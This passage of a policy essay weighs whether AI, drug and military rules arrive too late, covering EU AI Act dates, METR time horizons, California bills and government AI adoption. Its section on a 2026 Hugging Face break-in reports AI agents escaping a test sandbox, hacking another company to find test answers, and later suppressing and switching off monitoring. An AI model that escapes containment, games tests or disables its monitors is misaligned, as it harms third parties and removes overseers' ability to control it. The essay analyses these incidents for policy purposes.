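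| US refusal of thalidomide | Kelsey insisted on it | Yes, by approving the drug later |
| Approval of Vioxx | A trial supplied it a year later, but the response was slow | Yes, for future patients |
| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | Officials did not wait for a second outbreak | They could stop, but not take back injections |
| Operation Warp Speed | Large trials came before public use | Spare doses, yes; injections, no |
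| Large reactors in the 1960s | Orders came before operating experience | Only at great expense |
| German reactor closures | The safety review found no urgent defect | Hardly at all after dismantling |

Regulators sometimes need evidence of a kind they don't usually collect. Trials for the swine flu campaign settled the vaccine doses and measured the common side effects, but the main uncertainty was whether a pandemic would come, which no vaccine trial could show. Someone who checked only that the testing was complete would have approved the plan.

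Often only part of a decision can be reversed. An official can cancel a vaccine order but can't remove the vaccine from a patient. It therefore made sense for Warp Speed to hurry manufacturing but not the first public injections. Sencer's mistake was deciding on both at once, though each decision might have been right at the proper time. Being able to stop also helps little unless someone is watching for trouble and has the authority to act, which the FDA's response to Vioxx lacked for several years.

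People can also die while governments wait for evidence. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and about 300,000 Americans died before the first authorisations in December. A government that had offered the vaccine to elderly volunteers in the summer might have saved many of them. But it would have had to choose among candidates without knowing which worked. Merck, for example, abandoned both of its vaccines in January 2021 because they produced weak immunity.

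A few scientists proposed getting the evidence sooner by vaccinating young, healthy volunteers and deliberately exposing them to the virus. Such a trial needs perhaps a hundred people and some weeks, because researchers don't have to wait for participants to catch the disease by chance. It would have provided less evidence about rare side effects and protection for old people, and the volunteers would have faced a disease with no good treatment. Britain approved the first such study of Covid in February 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine.

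## Do AI laws arrive too late, and would earlier laws have been better?

Unlike new drugs, most AI products go on sale without government approval, so they spread while legislators debate. The AI laws passed so far took one to seven years to go from first draft to full effect. That is slow compared with AI development, but an earlier law would have been better only if it had addressed the right danger.

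### From first draft to full effect

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. It changed little at first because most of its obligations had later start dates. *AI Act*, a timeline by European Parliament researchers updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act comes into force | August 2024 | 40 |
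| Bans on the most harmful practices apply | February 2025 | 46 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 52 |
| The Commission can fine the makers of those models | August 2026 | 64 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | December 2027 | 80 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 | 88 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators moved them in mid-2026 through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the Act, so without standards it has to guess what the general wording requires. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and the first standard appeared only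 in October 2026. A faster vote in the European Parliament would not have shortened this part of the delay.

The amendment took only about seven months from proposal to adoption. European legislators can evidently move quickly when a deadline is close and most of them agree, as they did here in wanting more time.

American states have been faster. California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, was introduced in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026, 12 months after it was introduced. Counting from California's first bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, the process took 23 months. New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect 22 months later, in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, takes effect the same month. It will require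 independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The states were faster partly because they attempted less. Their laws apply to a few large companies and let each company write its own safety plan, so nobody has to agree on technical standards first. The AI Act, by contrast, covers uses as different as exam grading and medical devices. None of these figures includes the time before anyone drafted a bill, so the full decision lag is longer in each case.

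### What a doubling time measures

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR pays specialists to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

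P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model that succeeds at a task usually finishes it several times faster than a person.

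*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. At that doubling rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2,200 in 40 months (2^(40/3.6)) and about 10 in 12 months, the time SB 53 took.

These multiples are only a rough guide to how outdated a law will be. The 3.6-month figure describes recent progress, and METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Horizons therefore probably doubled five or six times while Europe was debating the AI Act. A law started today that took just as long would face eleven doublings if the recent trend continued. The horizon would then grow from 27 hours to about 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work, which is too long to measure by timing a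 person on the task.

Even the present figures rest on few human timings. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, found that allowing for this kind of uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

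Some doublings of task length are also harder for AI models to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to reject McGuire's claim in *The Coming AI Backlash* that at the current rate models will be "250 times more capable" by the 2028 election. Eight doublings multiply task length by about 250, but nobody has a unit for measuring capability itself.

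The measure also favours the work that AI does best, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and most have answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A longer horizon doesn't necessarily make a law obsolete. A duty to report accidents works as well for a model with a 27-hour horizon as for one with a 2-hour horizon, but a rule that lists particular uses or sets a limit on computing power may need constant revision.

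### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act on early, weak evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, harm may occur before protections are in place. *The Pacing Problem Is Structural* (Diallo, 2026) points out that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI uses the same term.

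The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's control dilemma, but Collingridge worried mainly about technologies that become too entrenched to change. The evidence dilemma also applies to a danger that appears suddenly in a system that hardly anyone uses yet.

The problem can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose clear evidence of a danger will arrive E months from now, the harm will come H months from now, and a law takes L months. A government that waits for the evidence is in time only if

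E + L ≤ H

so the warning, H − E, has to be at least as long as the law takes. With 18 months' warning, a law that takes 12 months would arrive in time and one that takes 40 would be almost two years late. The slower government would have to start 22 months before it had clear evidence, when it is most likely to write the wrong rule. Being able to legislate faster would therefore let it wait for better evidence, which is an argument for speed that even a cautious legislator could accept.

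On 27 September 2026 the New York Times reported that governments were falling further behind AI, and that the gap was one of the widest ever between a technology and policymaking. The report, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. A British member of parliament said that governments think in years, not weeks or months. Dozens of US federal bills had not come to a vote. The EU had appointed its scientific panel on advanced models only in June, almost two years after the AI Act came into force, and the Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people.

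Interviews can't show whether the gap is among the widest ever, and slowness doesn't explain all of it. President Trump has called AI safety risks a hoax and says regulation would help China. His opposition is a policy choice, which a faster Congress might have turned into law sooner. The understaffed European unit is better evidence of slowness, because the EU took years to hire people who could regulate these models after deciding to do so.

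### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and according to a complaint California later filed, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

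OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Public bodies then responded at very different speeds.

| Date in 2026 | Public body | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | White House | Was monitoring the incident |
| 23 July | FBI | Declined to comment |
| Summer | US Congress | One member proposed a law requiring a "kill switch", but too few others were interested |
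| September | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation, then served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September |
| Late September | European Commission | Was still discussing whether AI needed tougher rules |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

The two July entries come from *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) and *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Monitoring would not count as a response under Liu's test. The first entry that clearly would count is California's investigation, which came six to ten weeks after the announcement. The lawsuit came 118 days after the announcement, which is fast for a complex lawsuit but slightly longer than one of METR's doublings.

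The attack was over before it was announced, so no public body could have stopped it by responding faster to the announcement. The delay matters more for what happened next. In early October, while California was still investigating, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The company says it has built more isolated test environments since July and restricted internet access. It did this without a court order, and no authority asked a judge to require such measures until November.

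European law had two gaps. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product's release, so the break-in fell into what Parekh calls a grey zone. And even if the Act had clearly applied, the Commission could not have fined the maker of a general-purpose model until 2 August, a few weeks after the attack. Passing the Act earlier could have closed the second gap, but not the first.

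### What the first draft of the AI Act missed

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by the risk of their intended use. A program that screened job applicants was high-risk, while one that filtered spam was not. This made sense when most systems did one job, but the categories were a poor fit for ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months later. It can screen applicants, write spam or tutor a child, and its makers don't know which of these a customer will ask for.

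The Council, which represents the EU's governments, and the European Parliament had to add a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models by what they can do instead of what they are for. Developers of the largest models have extra duties, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, which is a sensible precaution because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

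If the EU had passed the 2021 text within a year, the law would have barely addressed the most important AI systems of the decade. Slow lawmaking did some good in this case, but by luck, because the EU was not delaying the bill in anticipation of chatbots. The benefit was also limited, because the EU could have passed the first version and added rules for these systems later. The Digital Omnibus shows that it can amend the Act in about seven months. But companies that had already spent money complying with the first version might have resisted a second, and legislators may lose interest once a law has passed.

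The high-risk rules are a less favorable example because they did not improve with time. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that these rules demand too much and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time, with changes that were "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies face the same excessive rules in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026. They have also had another 16 months of uncertainty, which was Madison's complaint about unstable laws.

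The same amendment also banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, written for an EU research project. The bans started to apply on 2 December 2026, about six months after the amendment passed. There was little left to deliberate about because the evidence of harm was clear and almost nobody defended the tools.

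### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In California, an early AI bill can be compared directly with a later law. The early bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report certain safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

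SB 53, the law that replaced SB 1047, defines a reportable incident more narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, that counts when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and started inside a test of hacking skills, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it. The duty to report would probably have been clearer under SB 1047, though a lawyer could still have disputed the link to a catastrophe.

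It might also have revealed problems earlier. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the 80 may have come after July, and some may have been too minor for either law to cover. Still, an official who had read reports of even a few escapes in the spring would have had reason to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests.

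Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", because it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the cost threshold, which would have become less useful as training became cheaper. It is a weaker objection to the reporting duty, which would have given legislators the evidence they lacked, and they could have lowered the threshold later. In this case, the earlier bill looks better than the later law, although a single incident can't settle which would have worked better over ten years.

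### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, warn against a different kind of haste. They think American technology policy has built up a debt because the government keeps relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare this to "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts taken to finish software on time. A shortcut can be worth taking, but each new feature built on it takes more work, until the team has to stop and rebuild.

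Their examples are from 2026. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal talks. The government acted within days, but it set no standard that the next company could follow and left little for a court to review.

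They are just as doubtful about a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to let the AI industry regulate itself through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. They argue that FINRA works because Congress passed the laws it enforces and a government agency supervises it, and that an AI version would have no such laws or supervision. They want Congress to set up an expert agency that could require safety tests, protect personal data and promote competition.

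Most of the debt they describe comes from waiting, so their argument doesn't support holding off until legislators can do the job properly. Congress never passed rules for the data brokers, cloud companies and app stores that AI now depends on, so officials facing an urgent problem had only old tools. The delay and the quick fixes together caused the trouble. However, they propose a new agency with duties so broad that creating it could easily take as long as the AI Act did. They accept that narrow laws for a few AI developers "may be necessary today", which suggests passing those first.

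The comparison with software is also limited because legislators often write statutes in general terms so that courts can apply them to things nobody foresaw, while old code breaks when programmers build something unexpected on it.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, doubt that governments have so little time. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI methods are invented quickly, but that building useful products and changing how people and organisations work take longer. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy too, with the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

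If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the harms that the AI Act addresses would arrive only as fast as AI is adopted, so METR's doublings are the wrong measure to compare with the Act's pace. Institutions would have time to notice problems and respond, as they did with cars. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that gather evidence and make society more resilient over drastic limits on developing AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they don't claim that a normal technology is harmless.

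In his latest comment on the evidence, in November 2026, Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them, Newsroom America reported. He also said that fully understanding AI's abilities would take much more work.

Some of this year's evidence supports them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolations gave lengths 33 times greater than OpenAI's figure and 41 times greater than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and the companies don't measure tasks exactly as METR does, but these limitations are unlikely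 to explain such large gaps. If AI struggles with messy work inside the companies that build it, hospitals and law firms will probably take even longer to put it to use.

But the Pentagon's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release is evidence against them. The order is meant to speed up adoption in a field where mistakes can kill people. Adoption there was slow partly because of caution, which officials can decide to drop.

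The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for their view, because it didn't depend on adoption. The agents broke into another company's servers during a test, without any business first having to reorganise itself. Slow adoption gives lawmakers time to deal with harms from using AI, but no extra time to deal with harms from developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack was an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, such as better isolation and liability for the damage. That is a good answer for this attack, but it would be much weaker if a more capable system did something irreversible during a test, since society would get no period of gradual spread in which to learn.

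### What older laws can reach

California's lawsuit tests how far old laws can apply to AI. It relies on the state's ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which was in California's first civil code in 1872. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices endanger the whole community. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

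The claim about misleading the public is a familiar kind, since the law treats exaggerating the safety of an AI model the same as exaggerating the safety of a ladder. The nuisance claim is less certain, because the state would have to persuade a judge that careless testing threatens the public at large, when the known damage was to one company and some of its customers. The fines may not be much of a deterrent. At $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000. But a judge might count violations differently, and the state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices and change them, which could matter far more.

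Existing law also covers many everyday harms from AI. A bank that refuses people loans because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Someone who uses an AI agent to steal data from a company's servers commits the same crime as any other hacker. Enforcing these laws requires investigators who understand AI, but legislators don't have to write new laws.

Hacking that no person intended is harder to address under existing law. The main federal law against hacking, passed in 1986, mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim could sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done and only if it knew who was responsible.

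Older law also generally doesn't require a company to report a failure that hurt nobody outside it. This is a serious gap, because regulators can learn from near misses before outsiders are hurt. Older law has a similar gap for dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that government investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid. The law punishes a bomber severely, but it sets few requirements for companies to find and fix such weaknesses in their models beforehand.

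Courts are least useful when a disaster is too large to compensate. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most a fifth of that amount, and a lawsuit could not bring back anyone who died. Like the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, such a company has too little reason to be careful.

Legislators had good reason to act early on that danger and on hidden failures, even if they got details wrong. A duty to report lost control of a model depends on few predictions about the technology, and legislators could easily repeal it if the reports proved useless. The case for passing the AI Act's high-risk rules sooner is much weaker. Those rules depend on detailed guesses about how people will use AI, older law already covers some of the same harms, and the standards would not have been ready.

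## What if governments take up AI more slowly than companies and rival states?

Once a law on AI passes, officials have to work out whether companies are complying. If companies use AI to work faster and officials don't, even a good law may be hard to enforce. But a government that doesn't use AI also avoids the mistakes AI makes, so slow adoption could still be safer, depending largely on what others do with AI in the meantime.

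### The AI adoption gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob argues that it is too risky for the US government to delay adopting AI. Vaintrob thinks officials without AI may be unable to follow fast-moving problems that AI causes, let alone respond to them. If a company's AI systems take thousands of consequential actions a day, inspectors who read reports without AI's help will see very few of those actions.

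Elected institutions could also lose influence to groups that adopt AI sooner. Companies might use AI to lobby more effectively, or escape oversight through their position as suppliers. Power could shift within government too, where the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts when Vaintrob wrote.

Vaintrob also worries that a government that puts off adopting AI will end up adopting it in a rush after a crisis or an embarrassing failure, much as budgets that hardly change for years can suddenly jump. Agencies would then have little time to test systems or train staff. The systems would probably also be more capable by then, and so more dangerous to install carelessly.

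Vaintrob takes the risks of hasty adoption as seriously as those of slow adoption. Whoever controls the government's AI systems could bias them or use them to reach sensitive data. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict, and agencies that rely on a few AI companies may regulate them less strictly. She therefore rejects any general policy of speeding up or slowing down, and would judge each measure by its benefits and risks.

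She also expects a fixed delay to leave government further behind as AI progress accelerates. If METR's recent trend continues, an agency that runs a year behind would have a model that can do 2.7-hour tasks when the best model can do 27-hour tasks, and 27-hour tasks when the best can do 270-hour tasks. The ratio stays at ten, but the difference grows from about 24 hours to 243. The growing difference matters a great deal to an office that has to check the work of the most advanced systems, but hardly at all to one that summarises letters.

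### Federal AI use in 2026

Vaintrob relied partly on surveys in which public-sector staff reported using AI less than most Americans did. That gap has nearly closed. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 43 per cent of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41 per cent in the private sector. Frequent use was still slightly more common in the private sector, at 25 per cent compared with 21 per cent. Government may also still trail in comparable work, because a larger share of government jobs are desk jobs, which suit AI. In the public sector, 37 per cent of employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53 per cent in the private sector.

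Federal agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence services. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in 2025, up 69 per cent from 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026) put the rise at 105 per cent because it used a lower figure for 2024.

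Both figures probably overstate the growth. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 69 per cent figure falls to about 50 per cent. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses for which agencies gave a stage were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

Safeguards lag behind the government's use of AI. Agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the main basis for an important decision. Brookings found that agencies had not reported some of this information for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation. Some agencies may have run the tests without reporting them, but outsiders have no way to know.

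The Pentagon has moved much faster. It had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, and 1.5 million by June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By the end of August the platform had 1.7 million users, more than half the workforce (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). The launch was so abrupt that one army office wondered whether hackers had created the pop-up inviting staff to use AI. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the work produced with these tools was any good.

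For office software, hasty adoption now looks like a bigger danger than slow adoption. Vaintrob expected a crisis to cause the rush, but staff cuts can also cause one. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to keep a person checking what an AI system does, because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously, which is sensible, but someone still has to respond to the alarms.

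### Willingness and competence

Critics of Vaintrob's argument say that a lack of will hinders AI regulation more than a lack of competence does. Recent history partly supports them, since better software in congressional offices would probably not have brought the stalled federal AI bills to a vote.

Suppose a government must be both willing and competent to regulate well, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of being willing and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of being competent. The chance of good regulation is then 5 per cent. Making the government fully competent would raise that chance to only 10 per cent, while making it fully willing would raise the chance to 50 per cent.

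A government can become willing to regulate AI within weeks of a disaster, but it needs years to build the competence to do so, as the EU found when it had to staff its AI Act. If it starts hiring experts only once it wants to regulate, it will make its most important decisions without them.

A better reply to Vaintrob is that using AI and understanding it are different skills. An official who drafts emails with a chatbot doesn't learn how to test a new model for dangerous abilities. Brookings found that federal agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026. So AI use grew while the government was recruiting fewer people who could judge it. More adoption of this kind would do little to improve oversight, and might make officials more reluctant to restrict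 products they use every day.

### A three-year delay when technology moves 30 times faster

In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, Tom Davidson, who also works at Forethought, considers how slow adoption could leave an army with outdated weapons. Many people who study advanced AI expect it to speed up research, including research on AI itself. If technology advances 30 times faster than in recent history, an army that takes three years to buy a weapon fields equipment that is behind by the equivalent of 3 × 30 = 90 years of progress at the recent pace, which Davidson rounds up to 100.

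The US military spends about $1 trillion a year. Davidson suggests that a company or a clique within government, with technology 30 to 100 years ahead of the military's, might defeat it for $10 billion. No legitimate body could exploit this opportunity, because only the military is allowed to buy weapons and it buys them slowly.

The thirtyfold figure is an assumption, and it is demanding. AI may design a weapon in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build and test it. If a share f of development stays at its old pace and the rest becomes a times faster, the overall speed-up is

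1/(f + (1 − f)/a)

If physical construction and testing take 20 per cent of development time and everything else becomes 100 times faster, development as a whole becomes only 4.8 times faster. For it to become 30 times faster, no more than about 2 per cent of the work could stay at the old pace. RAND's estimate for testing fixed-wing aircraft is about ten times that share, though it measures cost, not time. Davidson could answer that simulations will replace many tests and robots will build factories faster. That may eventually happen, and software for attacking computer networks needs no factory.

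The small actor needs time to build its weapons too, so the technological gap depends on the difference between the two delays.

| Speed-up | Army's delay | Small actor's delay | Gap in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 3 years | None | 90 |
| 30 times | 3 years | 2 years | 30 |
| 4.8 times | 3 years | 2 years | About 5 |
| 30 times | 12 years | 2 years | 300 |

Davidson's figure of 90 years depends on the small actor having no delay. But his three-year delay for the army is short, since the largest American weapon programmes take about 12 years to deliver anything usable. The gap could therefore be much smaller or much larger than he suggests.

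The war in Ukraine gives some evidence of how fast designs can become weapons. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026), an article for the US Army War College, reports that the Russian makers of the Lancet, a drone that explodes on its target, respond within weeks to problems that its operators find. Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to use. Ukraine also gets commercial technology such as drones and AI vision systems into combat within weeks. Production can grow quickly too, as Britain delivered 10,000 drones to Ukraine in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025.

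But these are improvements to familiar machines, made by firms that already had factories and could test their products in battle every day. A company working secretly in peacetime would not get that feedback. The evidence supports a delay of weeks for a better drone, but not for a weapon based on decades of new science.

Even a large technological lead might not make up for having a hundredth of the budget. In a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, a force's strength equals the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. If both sides pay the same for each weapon, the smaller force has a hundredth as many and needs weapons 10,000 times as good to match the larger one. Its task is even harder because $1 trillion is only one year's spending, and the army also has equipment from earlier decades, including nuclear missiles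 that remain deadly however old they are.

CNAS (2020) similarly held that technology alone rarely brings a decisive advantage. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes the habit of expecting such an advantage to wishful thinking, a military culture of confidence, and programme managers who need funding. Anyone who estimates the power of a machine that doesn't exist can make the same mistake, including Davidson, who isn't trying to sell a weapon.

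Lanchester's model assumes that the two sides wear each other down, but a clever attacker would avoid that kind of fight. An attacker who disabled an army's communications with a cyberattack, for example, would not have to destroy its tanks one by one. Cheap weapons already destroy expensive ones. A Lancet drone costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often hits equipment worth millions, so cost ratios of a hundred to one occur in single attacks. But Russia had not won the war by mid-2024, after roughly 2,800 documented Lancet strikes.

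The plot would also have to stay secret, because police could stop a company with better technology than theirs by arresting its managers before the weapons exist. Attack software would be easier to hide, since writing it doesn't attract attention the way buying explosives or testing missiles does. A clique inside government is more worrying than a company, because it could classify the project and order inspectors to stay away.

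Davidson's scenario is therefore doubtful as a forecast of armies losing to $10 billion start-ups, but more convincing as a warning about software and about officials who can bypass the normal process. He suggests making military procurement much faster, perhaps with automation, but also monitoring more closely for secret weapons work and delaying rapid technical progress until procurement is both fast and safe.

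### Rivalry with China

American officials more often worry about falling behind another state. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argue that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. Both are former defence officials, and Plumb once ran the Pentagon's chief AI office. They objected when the department moved that office from its senior leadership to its research arm in August 2025. They feared that the armed forces would take the move as a sign that AI was still an experiment, and that AI projects would have to go back through the slow budget process.

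Their best example of what AI can do is a programme that helps command centres combine and act on large amounts of data. Its future users worked directly with the developers, who had a basic working version in 18 months. Six months later it was in use worldwide. They also say AI can draft a contract in hours instead of weeks.

The growth of GenAI.mil since then suggests that the reorganisation did not stop the spread of office tools. But tools for routine paperwork won't decide a war over Taiwan, and their spread is only part of what Plumb and Horowitz meant by adoption.

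Ruzic argues that sanctions and battlefield pressure pushed Russia to value cheap weapons and quick changes, while Western buyers valued accuracy, reliability and compliance. In his view, China combines Russian speed with Western technology because its government moves commercial AI into military use through established channels. He also cites 2023 and 2025 articles in a Chinese military newspaper that, in his reading, treat the time Western forces spend on human review and certification as a weakness to exploit.

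The Russian evidence is better on speed than on results. The Lancet's 77.7 per cent hit rate is Russia's own claim, and Ruzic acknowledges that Russian secrecy makes failures hard to count. He infers his account of China from exercises and publications because outsiders cannot see how China's military buys AI. Newspaper articles show what some Chinese strategists want to do, which may be far from what their forces can do.

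The usual reply to the rivalry argument is that racing makes accidents more likely. Vaintrob warns that other countries may see American adoption of AI as a threat and speed up their own, starting an increasingly reckless race to automate. A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if both governments are sensible. A country that skips safety tests while its rival runs them gains 5 points, and the rival loses 5. Skipping tests also causes accidents that take 2 points from the country and 1 from its rival.

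| | China runs tests | China skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| US runs tests | 0 for both | US −6, China +3 |
| US skips tests | US +3, China −6 | −3 for both |

The United States does better by skipping tests whether or not China tests, and the same is true for China. Both therefore skip them and get a payoff of −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both tested. Critics are right that the race harms both countries, but each government is also right that it would suffer by holding back alone.

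This result holds only if the advantage is worth more than the accidents a country inflicts on itself. If the advantage were worth only 1, each country would do better to run the tests, whatever the other did. Untested weapons often disappoint, as the F-35 and the Patriot did, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. The argument for racing is strongest where testing adds years and barely improves the weapon. It is weakest for systems that could start a war by mistake, because the harm from an accident could exceed any advantage. A faster route for contracts or maintenance forecasts carries little of this danger, and most of Plumb and Horowitz's best cases for speed are of this kind.

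### The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis

Deciding to use force is different from deciding to buy a weapon, and there is good evidence that a few days' thought can improve a decision to use force. On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He first met his advisers about it before lunch that day, and towards the end of the meeting he said, "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles", according to a transcript from the JFK Library. He was still unsure whether to bomb airfields as well, or to invade.

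Kennedy's advisers mostly discussed how to attack. General Maxwell Taylor wanted a surprise air strike and a naval blockade to keep out more missiles. McNamara, the defence secretary, thought a strike would have to hit aircraft and airfields too, and might kill two or three thousand Cubans. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, offered the main alternative, which was to warn allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before doing anything. That afternoon the military chiefs and McNamara agreed that an attack should cover all significant military targets in Cuba, according to the JFK Library.

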